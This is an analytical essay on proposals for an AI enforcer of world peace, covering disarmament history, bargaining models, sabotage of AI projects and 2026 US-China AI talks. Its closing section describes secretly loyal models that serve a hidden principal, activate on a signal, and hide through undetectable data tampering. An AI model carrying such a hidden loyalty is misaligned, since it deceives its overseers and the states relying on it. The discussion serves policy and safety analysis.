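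A government could commit a bland violation by politely refusing to let inspectors into one factory. If the world force threatened to destroy the capital, nobody would believe it. A threat to bomb the factory would be more plausible, but the force would have to be sure it had the right one. Occupying the surrounding region would take a large army and might last years, and a blockade of the country would work slowly. A state could also break the rules in ten small steps, none of which seemed worth a war.

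Whether the force should have nuclear weapons is an equally difficult question. The first state to build a few bombs could deter a force that had none. A nuclear-armed force could threaten to retaliate, but only by threatening to kill civilians for what their government had done. It would also have the world's only nuclear arsenal, and every state would want to know who controlled it.

The main military advantage of Schelling's idea of basing the force inside the large industrial countries is speed. A garrison next to a nuclear plant might occupy it within hours, while troops from an island base such as Zanzibar would have to cross an ocean and fight their way ashore. But a government planning to rearm would attack the local garrison first, so the surprise attack that Schelling worried about in 1960 would become easier.

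According to *Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force*, Schelling also argued that any force that was more than ceremonial would need a strategy, with its missions built into its organisation and doctrine. Governments would compete to set that strategy because it would shape world politics. In a note to *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force*, he pointed out that NATO could not openly plan for some contingencies because they were too sensitive. A world force would have to plan for war against its own members, including those that paid for most of it.

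### A disarmed world ready to rearm

Schelling returned to the subject in 2009, after former American officials, including Henry Kissinger, had revived the goal of abolishing nuclear weapons. He complained that hardly anyone had asked whether a world without them would be safer than one with a few. He compared asking whether a country "has" the bomb to asking whether Switzerland has an army. It didn't really, he said, but could have one tomorrow if it decided today. For nuclear weapons, the useful answer is a schedule of how many a government could produce and how soon. The first two American weapons took about five years. Schelling guessed that India, which already knew how to build them, might need a few weeks or less.

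No treaty can abolish this knowledge, and he doubted that inspectors could find all the material, because enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer. A responsible government would therefore make sure it could get some in a crisis, since it would have to assume that other responsible governments were doing the same. If a major war seemed likely, each would race to build weapons first.

The winner of the race could bomb its rivals' laboratories while it built more weapons, demand under threat of nuclear attack that they stop and admit its inspectors, or try to kill their leaders and demand surrender. It could call any of these self-defence. Schelling thought governments might just possibly agree instead to rearm together under the existing inspections, each up to a small deterrent force. But he expected that the urge to strike first would dominate, and concluded: "Every crisis would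 be a nuclear crisis, any war could become a nuclear war."

In *Freezer Burn, Part II*, Alex Bollfrass (2009), who worked on disarmament at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, answered that Schelling had exaggerated the power of a handful of bombs. He borrowed the writer Ward Wilson's argument that nuclear weapons are good at destroying cities, but wars end when armies face defeat. In the American Civil War, General Sherman burned Atlanta and the Union captured Richmond, yet the Confederacy fought on until its armies were surrounded. Japan's surrender within a week of the bombing of Nagasaki casts some doubt on this argument, but the Soviet Union had also just declared war on Japan, and historians still disagree about which mattered more.

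Bollfrass also argued that the great powers would never have disarmed without first setting up a much stronger enforcement process than the present Security Council. A swift conventional response to any violation would leave a cheat with little to gain and its rivals with less reason to panic. He thought that only the United States and Russia could hide enough material, and that they would not have disarmed without first settling their differences. This last argument relies too much on political conditions at the time of signing. Relations between the two countries were far better in 1992 than in 2022, and a disarmament treaty would have to survive that kind of change.

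Michael O'Hanlon took a position between these two in a 2012 paper for Brookings, another Washington think tank. He did not oppose abolition, but he wanted any treaty to include clear rules for how the major powers might consider rearming after a violation. Such rules would make the race to rearm more orderly, but they would also mean relying on another state's nuclear weapons, rather than a world force, as the last resort against a state that cheats.

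### A breakout in 90 days

How much a robust enforcement process would help depends partly on its speed. Suppose a state starts secretly building a bomb and needs 90 days to finish it. Monitors detect the work after 30 days, a council takes 60 days to decide what to do, and its force needs 20 days to seize or destroy the site. The force finishes on day 110, when the state has had its bomb for 20 days. An AI enforcer that decides in one day, but takes just as long to detect the work and to seize or destroy the site, finishes on day 51, which is 39 days before the bomb would be ready.

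| Case | Detection | Decision | Action | Finished | Compared with the bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council, force ready | 30 days | 60 days | 20 days | Day 110 | 20 days late |
| AI enforcer, force ready | 30 days | 1 day | 20 days | Day 51 | 39 days early |
| AI enforcer, force not yet assembled | 30 days | 1 day | 80 days | Day 111 | 21 days late |
| AI enforcer, slow detection | 75 days | 1 day | 20 days | Day 96 | 6 days late |

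A quick decision doesn't help if governments still have to assemble the force, as they would under Article 43. It also doesn't help against a state that has secretly kept a finished bomb. The figure of 20 days of action holds only if the force wins, and an enforcer too weak to defeat a great power with a million soldiers and good air defences would lose however quickly it acted.

If a strong enough force is in place, speed could be a powerful deterrent. In this example, the council has to detect the work within 10 days to stop it, while the AI enforcer has 69 days. If detection is equally likely at any point in the 90 days, the council stops about 11 per cent of attempts and the enforcer about 77 per cent. A government that would lose as much by failing as it would gain by succeeding would make the attempt against the council but not against the enforcer. This supports Bollfrass in peacetime,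 but it is a weaker answer to Schelling, who was mostly worried about war. Leaders who already expect defeat and a trial have little more to lose, and might well try for a 23 per cent chance of success.

The enforcer probably shouldn't strike the day after an alarm, because most alarms from a large monitoring system could be false. It could spend 30 of its 39 spare days on inspections and still finish by day 81. A council also spends some of its 60 days on this kind of checking, so not all of that time is wasted. The enforcer's main advantage over a council is that no government can use the delay to protect an ally.

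### Bargaining over the specification

Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* proposes an AI night watchman that would stop invasions without a vote, by applying a specification the major powers had agreed on in advance. No power could block a particular decision, so the legal veto as it works in the Security Council would be gone. But each major power could still refuse to accept the specification until it contained what that power wanted.

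Neyman expects this and gives Taiwan as the example. Ideally, the night watchman would prevent a Chinese invasion of the island, but Neyman accepts that the specification might need an explicit exception to bring China in, which he calls sad but perhaps necessary. The exception would act as a veto cast in advance. In one respect it would be worse than a vote in the Council, because it would allow the invasion automatically, whereas the Council can debate an invasion when it happens and a permanent member may decide that a veto would be too embarrassing.

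Exceptions would also tend to cover the most dangerous places, because governments would use their bargaining power to exempt the territory they might fight over. If several powers each won an exception for the territory they cared about most, the night watchman could keep the peace in most of the world but not in the places where a great-power war was likely to start.

Neyman is optimistic about a compromise because the American states reached one in 1787. They disagreed about the slave trade and whether large and small states should have equal representation, but almost any union was better for them than none. Their terms make the comparison less encouraging. The Constitution barred Congress from banning the import of slaves before 1808, and the country later fought a civil war over slavery. It also guaranteed that no state could lose its equal vote in the Senate without its consent, which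 is still in force.

The major powers would also compare each proposed text with what they could get without it. One commenter under Neyman's post wrote that war is currently the last resort behind every negotiation. If the night watchman bans war, the specification has to settle, at least implicitly, what happens when two states cannot agree. A power that expects to grow stronger would lose by freezing present borders and property, and would want something in return. Another commenter asked why this needed an AI system. In his view, governments can already make strong commitments, and their trouble is that they don't know what they want to commit to.

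The specification would have to be more explicit than most treaties. Diplomats often settle disagreements with wording that each side can interpret in its own way, and NATO could leave its most sensitive contingencies unmentioned. If builders train a system on an ambiguous text, the system has to decide what the text means, perhaps during a crisis. Some ambiguities would remain anyway, and Neyman suggests several ways to resolve them. A panel of humans, AI systems, or humans with AI advice could act as a court. The night watchman could also simulate what a particular panel would decide, or work out a fair bargain among the world powers, weighted by their strength.

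Appointing a panel would give the powers another thing to fight over, as Neyman recognises. The proportional bargain has a more serious fault. If the rule is unclear about a naval blockade, a system that weighs each side's interests by its strength will usually interpret it in the stronger side's favour. This could have much the same effect as a veto, even though no government would cast one.

### Who can change the rules

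Neyman would require the major powers' consensus to amend the text but would not name those powers in it, because the United States and China might no longer be important in 100 years. The UN Charter names its five permanent members and has kept them in place through great changes in the balance of power. Leaving the powers unnamed avoids this, but someone then has to decide which countries count as major, and a country left out would have good reason to dispute the decision.

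Requiring consensus makes even sensible changes unlikely. Suppose each of five major powers has an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a good amendment. All five will agree only 33 per cent of the time. If four out of five were enough, the amendment would pass 74 per cent of the time, but a great power could then be bound by a rule it had rejected, and it might refuse to join on those terms.

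A veto in the Security Council prevents action, whereas a veto over amendments leaves the night watchman acting under the old rule. Suppose the night watchman treats columns of tanks as aggression but not naval blockades. Countries with large armies would want to correct this, but a country with a large navy could veto the change. This would revive the 1947 argument about whether troops should stay or go home when the Council was deadlocked, with much higher stakes.

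The founders could let any one major power switch off the AI enforcer. This would protect everyone from a faulty enforcer, but a power about to invade its neighbour could switch it off first. Requiring all the major powers to agree to a shutdown would remove that danger but make the enforcer very hard to stop.

Neyman's alternative of paired American and Chinese night watchmen would bring back the veto over individual decisions. He notes that the American system might try to stop an invasion of Taiwan while the Chinese system tried to stop the American one from intervening, and he leaves open how they would settle the conflict. His proposal to separate the system that decides from the system that checks the decision could also bring back the veto if rival powers built the two systems.

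### Overpowering a nuclear state

The legal veto has therefore moved from votes on single decisions to the specification, its interpretation and its amendment. The physical veto depends on whether the system could overpower a nuclear-armed state, as Neyman assumes it could in his example of a Russian invasion of Poland. Nobody has explained how it would do that against submarines at sea and missiles ready to launch, though he would answer that a superintelligence could find ways that people can't. If it could, it would remove the physical veto once it was operating. A nuclear power could ignore the weaker version of the system, which relies on diplomacy, much as Russia ignored the General Assembly in 2022.

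A nuclear power could also use its weapons to veto the system before it was running. Neyman himself fears that a state falling behind in AI might start a nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining a decisive advantage. The data centres would be visible from space, and a government that disliked the specification could threaten to destroy them while its missiles still worked. The great powers would therefore still have a physical veto at the founding, and they would have to decide whether to let anyone build a system that could take it away.

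## Sovereignty and the question of who disarms first

The founders of an AI enforcer would need either the consent of the great powers that could destroy it or a way to build it without them. To consent, each of those powers would have to give up the right to decide for itself when to fight and the arms to act on that decision. An enforcer with better sensors and faster decisions would still require them to give up both.

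### What the last word on force is worth

Egypt gets nearly all of its fresh water from the Nile, and Ethiopia has built a large dam upstream. The two governments argued for more than a decade over how much water Ethiopia should release in a drought. Egyptian leaders hinted during the dispute that they might use force, and Ethiopia had to allow for the possibility. If an AI enforcer blocked every air strike and invasion, such hints would no longer give Egypt any leverage, and it would have to rely on its legal arguments while Ethiopia controlled the water.

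An army is therefore useful even to a state that never goes to war. It also protects the state against a bad judgement by whoever settles its disputes, and it lets the state promise to defend its allies. Without an army, a state can hardly leave an agreement it regrets. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. A disarmed state could also tell an enforcer that it was withdrawing, but it could do little afterwards.

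Some countries would give up far more than others by accepting an enforcer. Costa Rica, which abolished its army in 1948, would give up almost nothing. The United States, China and Russia would give up the most, and the founders would need their consent more than any other country's.

### Whether a state can give up only part of its sovereignty

Federalists in the 1940s told governments that they would lose only a small part of their sovereignty, the part concerned with war. Hans Morgenthau thought sovereignty could not be divided this way. In *Politics Among Nations* (1948), he defined it as the supreme legal authority to make and enforce law within a territory, and argued that two bodies cannot both be supreme in the same place. They may share the work of government for years without anyone asking which is sovereign, but if they disagree about something vital, the one that prevails was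 sovereign all along.

The international lawyer Herbert Briggs reached a similar conclusion by different reasoning. In *The Problem of World Government*, Briggs (1947) argued that whether a body is a state depends on whether it can define the limits of its own authority, not on how many powers it holds. He was criticizing Thomas Finletter, an American lawyer who wanted a world government with only the powers needed to stop war. Briggs wrote that if that government could set its own limits, it would be a world state, however few powers it used. The alternative was an international body with authority granted and limited by a treaty.

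Briggs's test is easy to apply to an AI enforcer. Suppose the specification forbids preparations for an invasion, and India calls up 300,000 reservists for what it calls an exercise. If the enforcer decides whether this is a preparation, it sets its own limits and is a world state in Briggs's sense. If a panel of judges decides and the enforcer reliably obeys, the panel has final authority. If India decides, the world has returned to collective security.

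Morgenthau's argument is less convincing as a description of ordinary politics. American states and the federal government constantly disagree about their powers, but courts nearly always settle these disputes without force. A federation can leave the question of who has final authority unanswered for decades because it has many other functions. An authority responsible only for security exists for the crisis in which a powerful state wants to fight, so its founders could not leave open who would prevail.

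Morgenthau accepted that lasting peace would require a world state, but he thought humanity would fail John Stuart Mill's three tests of whether a government is possible. A people must be willing to accept the government, willing and able to do what is needed to preserve it, and willing to do what it requires of them. An AI enforcer would make the second and third tests easier to pass, since it could do much of its own defending and would require little of states beyond refraining from war, but people would still have to be willing to accept it.

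Briggs also warned against treating sovereignty as if it were power. If lawyers abolished the concept tomorrow, he wrote, the United States and the Soviet Union would still have their people, their resources and their industry. He made the same point about the "collective might" that was supposed to enforce world law. It would have to be located somewhere, and it would turn out to be Russian or American. An AI enforcer would also have to be located somewhere, and the engineers who built it would be citizens of particular countries.

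### Fear of war and fear of a rival

The federalists expected fear to persuade governments. The magazine editor Norman Cousins hoped that the common danger of atomic war would break down national sovereignty. Emery Reves, whose book *The Anatomy of Peace* was a bestseller in 1945, held that wars between states stop when their sovereign power passes to a larger unit. Together, these views implied that enough fear would lead states to create that larger unit, which would end the wars between them.

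Fagley (1946) answered them in *World Government vs. World Community*, an essay for American Protestants. He shared the eventual goal, but he thought Americans and Russians feared each other's atomic bombs rather than atomic war in general. The United States already had bombs, and Americans feared the ones the Soviet Union would later have. Such fear pushes states apart, and relations between the great powers had worsened since Hiroshima much faster than the talks on atomic control had advanced. He quoted Senator Arthur Vandenberg, who said that the Soviets "would not agree to a world state unless they ruled it", and that Americans would not either.

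The theologian Reinhold Niebuhr developed the argument in *The Illusion of World Government* (1949). He knew of no peoples who had formed a community because they feared one another, though many had done so because they feared the same enemy. He thought a government could hold an existing community together but had only limited power to create one. Fagley held much the same view and concluded from it that campaigning for world government could do harm, because Soviet newspapers were already calling proposals to rewrite the UN Charter an atomic threat.

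Eighty years later, governments talk about AI in much the same way. In November 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that AI-based attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). This is fear of a rival with AI, and it leads to a race. An AI system that had escaped everyone's control might be the common enemy that Niebuhr's argument requires, but the American and Chinese governments would have to fear it more than they fear each other, and each would probably ask first whether the other had built it.

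Niebuhr's argument, like the realists' argument about community, is weaker against an authority that handles only security. Two governments that detest each other can want the same narrow rule, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they banned atmospheric nuclear tests in 1963. But that treaty didn't require them to disarm, and either could have resumed testing within months.

### The American precedent

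Federalists replied by citing the union of 1787, in which separate states accepted a common government, and *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* relies on the same precedent. Neyman expects the major powers to have an advantage over the Americans because AI systems could help them find compromises.

The founders' arguments fit Niebuhr's view better than Neyman's. Fagley pointed out that the opening essays of *The Federalist*, the newspaper series written to win support for the Constitution, are about foreign danger. John Jay and Alexander Hamilton named Britain, France and Spain as the enemies, and Hamilton warned that separate states would fall prey to the intrigues of all three. Under a world authority, there are no foreigners to unite against. The Americans also shared a language and a legal tradition, and they had just fought a war together.

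The American case also differs because no state had to disarm first and trust the others to follow. The states kept their militias, and the federal army in 1789 had fewer than a thousand soldiers. The union grew strong over generations, among states that were not preparing to fight one another. An AI enforcer would have to be stronger than every member from its first day, or at least by the first time a member defied it.

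The states' consent was not entirely free either. The Articles of Confederation required all thirteen states to agree to any amendment, so the drafters provided that the new Constitution would take effect once nine states had ratified it, and only among those that had. Rhode Island held out until May 1790. By then the Senate had passed a bill to cut off its trade, and the state's convention ratified by 34 votes to 32. Founders of a world authority could put similar pressure on a small country, but not on China.

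AI might still be useful for drafting. Negotiators sometimes miss a bargain that would suit everyone, and a system that searches thousands of possible texts might find it. This would not help when both sides can see the bargain but neither believes the other will keep it.

### Powerful states and impartial judges

A commenter on Neyman's post compared the proposal to the United States acting as world policeman while promising not to abuse the position. He thought an AI system might do this better because it could judge impartially and would not use its surveillance for other ends. But he objected that governments have always been able to find people with little at stake in a dispute, and that powerful governments have rarely deferred to them.

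The record mostly supports him. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by arming rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply. China refused to take part in an arbitration over the South China Sea and rejected the ruling when it came in 2016. By contrast, Britain, then the strongest naval power in the world, accepted arbitration in 1872 over Confederate warships built in its yards and paid the United States 15.5 million dollars. But Britain was risking money, which it had plenty of, and it wanted good relations with Washington.

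In these cases, great powers refused to obey judges because they expected to lose and nobody could make them comply. Bias was not the reason, so a better judge would not have helped. An AI enforcer could make them comply once it was running, but that gives a government that expects to lose cases a reason to keep it from being built.

### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so some peaceful bargain ought to leave both better off than fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states still fail to reach one. One of his answers was the commitment problem. Two sides may prefer a bargain to war, but if the bargain will make one of them stronger, the other has to expect that side to demand more later.

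In 1946 Finletter rejected gradual progress towards world law because "the first step must necessarily be the final one", since no nation can give up its defences before it has security. Briggs replied that if this was true, there was no hope for a world state. He preferred to let the United Nations acquire authority gradually. His example was the Security Council's decision to keep a dispute between Iran and the Soviet Union on its agenda after both countries had asked for its removal.

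Disarmament can work if each step is small enough that the rival gains nothing by attacking. Suppose two equally strong states have agreed to split something worth 100 evenly, and each would lose 10 by fighting a war, whoever won. If one state disarms so far that its rival's chance of winning rises from 50 to 80 per cent, the rival expects 70 from attacking (80 minus the 10 lost in the war) and only 50 from keeping the agreement. The first state foresees this and refuses to disarm. If its first step raises the rival's chance only to 55 per cent, the rival expects 45 from attacking and has no reason to do it. The rival then takes a matching step, and the two are equally strong again. In this example, any step that raises the rival's chance of winning by less than ten points is safe, because the rival would lose more by fighting than it would gain from the better odds.

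Baruch and Gromyko each proposed a sequence in which the other side had to take a large first step. The planners of 1962 used smaller steps, which was the right method in principle, but it stops working at the step that makes the enforcer stronger than its members. After that, two states that discover a deception can no longer join forces to shut the enforcer down. The founders can make every other step as small as they like, but they cannot divide this one, and a state that takes it has to rely on its judgement of whom the enforcer will serve.

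### How much suspicion a bargain can survive

Suppose again that two states are dividing 100 units, that the winner of a war takes everything, and that each state loses 10 units by fighting, whether or not it wins. A state with probability *p* of winning expects 100*p* − 10 from war, and its rival expects 100(1 − *p*) − 10. These payoffs add up to 80 for any *p*. Peace preserves all 100 units, which leaves 20 more to share, so there is always a division that both states prefer to war.

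Now suppose the two states can guarantee the division only by handing their arms to an AI enforcer. Each state believes with probability *q* that the enforcer secretly serves its rival and will leave it nothing. A promised share *x* is then worth (1 − *q*)*x*, and a state will accept it only if that is at least what it expects from war. Its minimum share is therefore its war payoff divided by 1 − *q*. The two minimum shares add up to 80/(1 − *q*), and there is only 100 to divide, so a peaceful division exists only if *q* is at most 0.2.

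| Suspicion *q* | Minimum shares, equal strength | Minimum shares, odds of 70 to 30 | Total needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 and 40 | 60 and 20 | 80 |
| 0.1 | 44.4 and 44.4 | 66.7 and 22.2 | 88.9 |
| 0.2 | 50 and 50 | 75 and 25 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 57.1 and 57.1 | 85.7 and 28.6 | 114.3 |

As long as each state has at least a 10 per cent chance of winning, the balance of power affects each state's share but not the limit on suspicion. Below that, the weaker state expects a net loss from war and would accept a share of zero, so the limit depends only on the stronger state. For example, a state with a 95 per cent chance of winning expects 85 from war and will tolerate a suspicion of at most 15 per cent.

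Both states can suspect the enforcer of serving the other, even though they cannot both be right, because each knows only that it has not itself tampered with the enforcer. Two honest governments can therefore both reject an enforcer that serves neither of them.

The limit rises with the cost of war. If war cost each state 30 instead of 10, the war payoffs would add up to 40 and the bargain could survive a suspicion of 60 per cent. This supports the strongest form of the federalists' argument about the atomic bomb, that a sufficiently terrible war makes even a doubtful guardian worth accepting. But the alternative governments usually face is the armed peace they already have, rather than war. If armed peace costs each state only 5, in weapons and in the risk of war, the alternatives add up to 90 and the limit falls to 10 per cent.

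Suspicion may also be one-sided. Suppose the stronger state, with a 70 per cent chance of winning a war, builds the enforcer and knows that it is honest. Its minimum share is 60. The weaker state would have settled for 20 without any suspicion, and could be offered up to 40, so a deal is possible until its suspicion reaches 50 per cent. At that point the builder keeps no more than it could expect from war and gives its rival the whole benefit of peace as reassurance. A leading state that wanted to establish an enforcer by consent would need to offer generous terms, which are hard to justify to its own public. Inspecting the system's training could lower *q* and reduce the share the builder had to offer, but the weaker state would still have to accept the terms despite any remaining doubt.

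The model leaves a good deal out. Real governments may care more about avoiding total loss than about the average result, which would lower the limit. They may also distrust even a neutral enforcer, because a malfunction could ruin both of them.

The model shows what an AI enforcer could offer that a treaty cannot. Suppose one state's chance of winning a war will rise from 50 to 90 per cent over the next two years. Its promise to keep dividing things evenly is not very credible, since it will expect 80 from war by the end. Its rival expects 40 from fighting now and nothing from fighting later, so the rival has a motive to attack at once, which is Fearon's explanation of preventive war. An enforcer that was already running could hold the stronger state to an even division after the odds had changed. This would remove the commitment problem during operation, but both states would still face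 it when founding the enforcer, because they would have to give up, in a single step, the means to change their minds. The finding for the commitment problem is therefore "moved".

### A lead in AI compared with the atomic monopoly

In 1946 the United States asked other countries to accept inspection while it kept its bombs, and the offer failed. Its atomic lead gave it less leverage than it seemed to. The United States had about ten bombs in mid-1946, and the Soviet army was in central Europe. The American monopoly lasted until 1949, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from tightening its hold on eastern Europe or blockading Berlin.

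A lead in AI could be worth more than a lead in atomic bombs. A country with better AI systems can use them to build better ones, so its lead may grow, whereas owning bombs does not make the next one easier to design. A capable AI system can also find weaknesses in a rival's computers, speed up weapons research and add to the economy that pays for all of it, while a bomb is useful only for destroying things or threatening to. Much of what AI can do falls well short of an act of war. President Trump made the point at a press conference in November 2026, when he said that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd. SI stands for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI.

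Nobody knows whether he is right. Spies can copy a model, and rivals can learn from published research and from using the leader's products. Better software also takes time to turn into submarines or missile defences. But governments bargain over what they believe a lead is worth, and a government that believes it is about to win everything will not trade its position for an even share. AI therefore probably worsens this obstacle to founding a world government, because the leader has more to give up by stopping than the United States had in 1946, and its rival has more to fear from waiting.

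An agreement would be easiest while neither side knows who will be ahead. By November 2026 the American government believed it knew. Bessent said that China was probably "many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He had an interest in saying so because he was defending export controls, but a government that believes its rival is years behind will bargain accordingly.

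### Founding the enforcer without consent

A leader with a large enough advantage could skip the negotiation by building the enforcer, switching it on and announcing that wars were over. No other government would need to agree, so none could hold out for better terms. A commenter on Neyman's post thought this was one of the two likely ways for such a system to appear. In the other, which he called the "Cutthroat Path", a coalition of powers would run the system together while each was tempted to break away and seize a decisive advantage for itself. He doubted that this arrangement would be stable for long. Another commenter guessed that some people in AI companies were already considering the first route and could never admit it, which is plausible but impossible to check.

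Between 1945 and 1948 the philosopher Bertrand Russell argued several times that the United States should press the Soviet Union to join a world authority, and threaten war if necessary. Fagley considered a milder version, in which the Western democracies would federate first and invite other countries to join later. He thought this would make war more likely, and concluded that coercion offered even less hope than consent.

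Disarming other countries by threatening them with superior force is conquest, even if no one dies and the conqueror leaves their schools and tax systems alone. Under Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty is void if a state obtained it by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. An enforcer imposed this way would therefore have no valid treaty behind it and would have to rely on its own strength alone.

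Imposed disarmament has sometimes lasted. Japan adopted a constitution under American occupation in 1947 that renounced war, and it has never repealed the clause, though it has rebuilt considerable armed forces. The Treaty of Versailles limited the German army to 100,000 men in 1919, but Germany evaded the limit for years before Hitler openly renounced it in 1935. The victors of 1919 lost the will to enforce their terms, whereas the United States stayed in Japan and defended it. An AI enforcer would keep enforcing its terms unless its makers had allowed it to stop, so an imposed peace might last much longer than the one of 1919. This gives a country that would be disarmed a reason to act before the system is finished.

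### Sabotage before the enforcer is ready

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, predicted that any state's bid for sole control of superintelligence would provoke sabotage by its rivals. They could begin by spying on the project and secretly corrupting its training runs. If that failed, they could openly attack its power supply or computers, and eventually bomb the data centres. The paper called this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It argued that the great powers were already in such a standoff and proposed ways to make it more stable, such as building data centres away from cities.

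A project to build an AI enforcer would look like such a bid to outsiders. It would need the largest data centres and the best researchers, and its declared purpose would be to overpower every army on earth. Even rivals who thought the builder was honest would have reason to attack it if they preferred their present position to the one the enforcer would leave them in.

To illustrate that preference, suppose a rival's present position is worth 50 and it expects an imposed enforcer to leave it with 20. Sabotage reduces the rival's payoff by 10 whether or not it works, but preserves the 50 if it does, so it is worth trying if the chance of success is above one in three. If the builder promised the rival 40 and the rival believed it, sabotage would gain nothing even if it were sure to work. But a rival that sees a 30 per cent chance of ending up with nothing values the promise at 28, and sabotage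 is again worth trying if its chance of success is above about 45 per cent. The builder might retaliate, which would make sabotage less attractive than in this example. Even so, imposing the enforcer doesn't remove the commitment problem, because a leader that wants to build without interference still has to make promises that its rivals believe.

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of the research organisation RAND questioned the comparison with nuclear deterrence in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). One important difference is timing. A nuclear power that can survive a first strike can wait and retaliate, so it has little reason to shoot first. A saboteur has to act before the other side finishes, on whatever intelligence it has, because it may never get another chance.

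It is also hard to know when to act. The line the three writers had in mind was AI systems taking over the research that improves them. By the time a rival could be sure that a project had crossed that line, it might be too late to stop it. A nervous government would therefore be inclined to attack early, and might attack a project that had not handed its research to AI. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about the dangers of superintelligence, argued in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that states would need earlier and clearer lines.

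Sabotage may also fail. A developer can keep copies of a model in several places and repair a damaged data centre, so an attack might delay the developer by only a few months. Rivals can stop anyone from imposing an enforcer if sabotage works well, but they may turn to something more violent if they know it works badly.

### Where the United States and China stand

American and Chinese officials discussed AI alongside trade in September 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). A few days later, after President Xi Jinping visited Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that one uses the term "Super Intelligence" and the other "AI".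 In both, the purpose of the dialogue is to exchange views on risks and benefits. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026).

Bessent set out somewhat larger aims in a speech on 10 November. He expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In September, Trump had still been reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead.

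Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. In the official Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for AI to always remain under human control, and the two sides agreed to write an action plan for "strategic stability". The next day Bessent said on television that the presidents had agreed more specifically that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", but did not say what they would contain or when they would apply, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). A three-way meeting with President Putin produced only an agreement to keep talking about nuclear risks.

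The military understanding appears in no written statement from the summit, as VOA noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government has explained how it would work or be monitored, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, and they have yet to decide which operations count as major. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that without defined limits, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on the machine's recommendations. A human would still be involved in every decision but might have little influence on the outcome.

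Both governments are still competing hard. Three days before the summit, the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In September the American secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones. Trump has said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, which would presumably include a world authority to police it.

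None of the measures announced so far would take weapons or chips away from either side. Neither has had to disarm first, which is probably why the two governments could agree. An incident channel resembles the emergency link that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after they had given up on general disarmament. That link was useful for decades, though it didn't limit missiles. The next opportunity to go further is the summit expected in Miami in December.

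The direction of the talks is also a problem for anyone who wants an AI enforcer. In Neyman's example, the night watchman destroys a Russian invasion force on its own authority. Under the understanding that Bessent described, neither government would permit a major military action without a human involved. If an American and a Chinese official both had to approve each action, the enforcer would comply with the understanding, but each country would regain its veto. Turchin's AI Police would fit more easily, since people would still decide what to do about its reports.

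Some people who have thought about the problem for some time also oppose handing over control. Wang, one of the three writers who predicted sabotage, is now Meta's chief AI officer. VOA reported that on 22 November he published an essay that called for technology to give people more autonomy and argued that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI".

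## Checking whom the enforcer serves

A government that handed its arms to an AI enforcer would need to be fairly sure that the enforcer did not secretly work for someone else. In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman proposes letting the major powers see enough of the training to satisfy themselves that the builders used the agreed specification and hid nothing in the system. He admits this may be too much to expect, and would settle for an arrangement about half as good, in which the powers mostly trust the process.

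### Why a trained model is harder to check than an army

Rival states could have watched a human force by fairly ordinary means. Under the Clark-Sohn plan, they would have known the recruits' nationalities, the five commanders' names and the bases' locations. A plot to make the force serve one country would also have needed many people's help, and any of them could have exposed it. In September 1945 Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk at the Soviet embassy in Ottawa, left with documents that exposed a spy ring in Canada. A trained model has no staff who could expose a plot in this way, although the organisation that trains it may have some.

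Ordinary software is easier to check too, because programmers write its instructions and other programmers can read them. For a small program, they can even prove that it does what its designers intended. Peterson and colleagues cite seL4, the core of an operating system, which has such a proof and has withstood a full-scale test attack. The proof does assume that the hardware works as described. But nobody writes the instructions that decide how an AI model behaves. Banerjee and Aarne (2026) explain in *AI Integrity* that a model learns its behaviour from huge amounts of data, and that tampering with the data leaves no obvious trace in the finished system. That system is a file of billions or trillions of numbers, and the program that runs it can be identical whether the model serves everyone or only its builder.

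*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* (Kwon, Lamerton and colleagues, 2026) defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances the interests of a particular actor, the principal, without the knowledge of its operators, auditors or users. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* says that some loyalties would appear only on a particular signal, while others would lead the model to look for opportunities to help its principal in everything it did. An enforcer with a loyalty of the first kind might treat every country fairly for ten years and then, on that signal, classify one country's invasion force as a military exercise.

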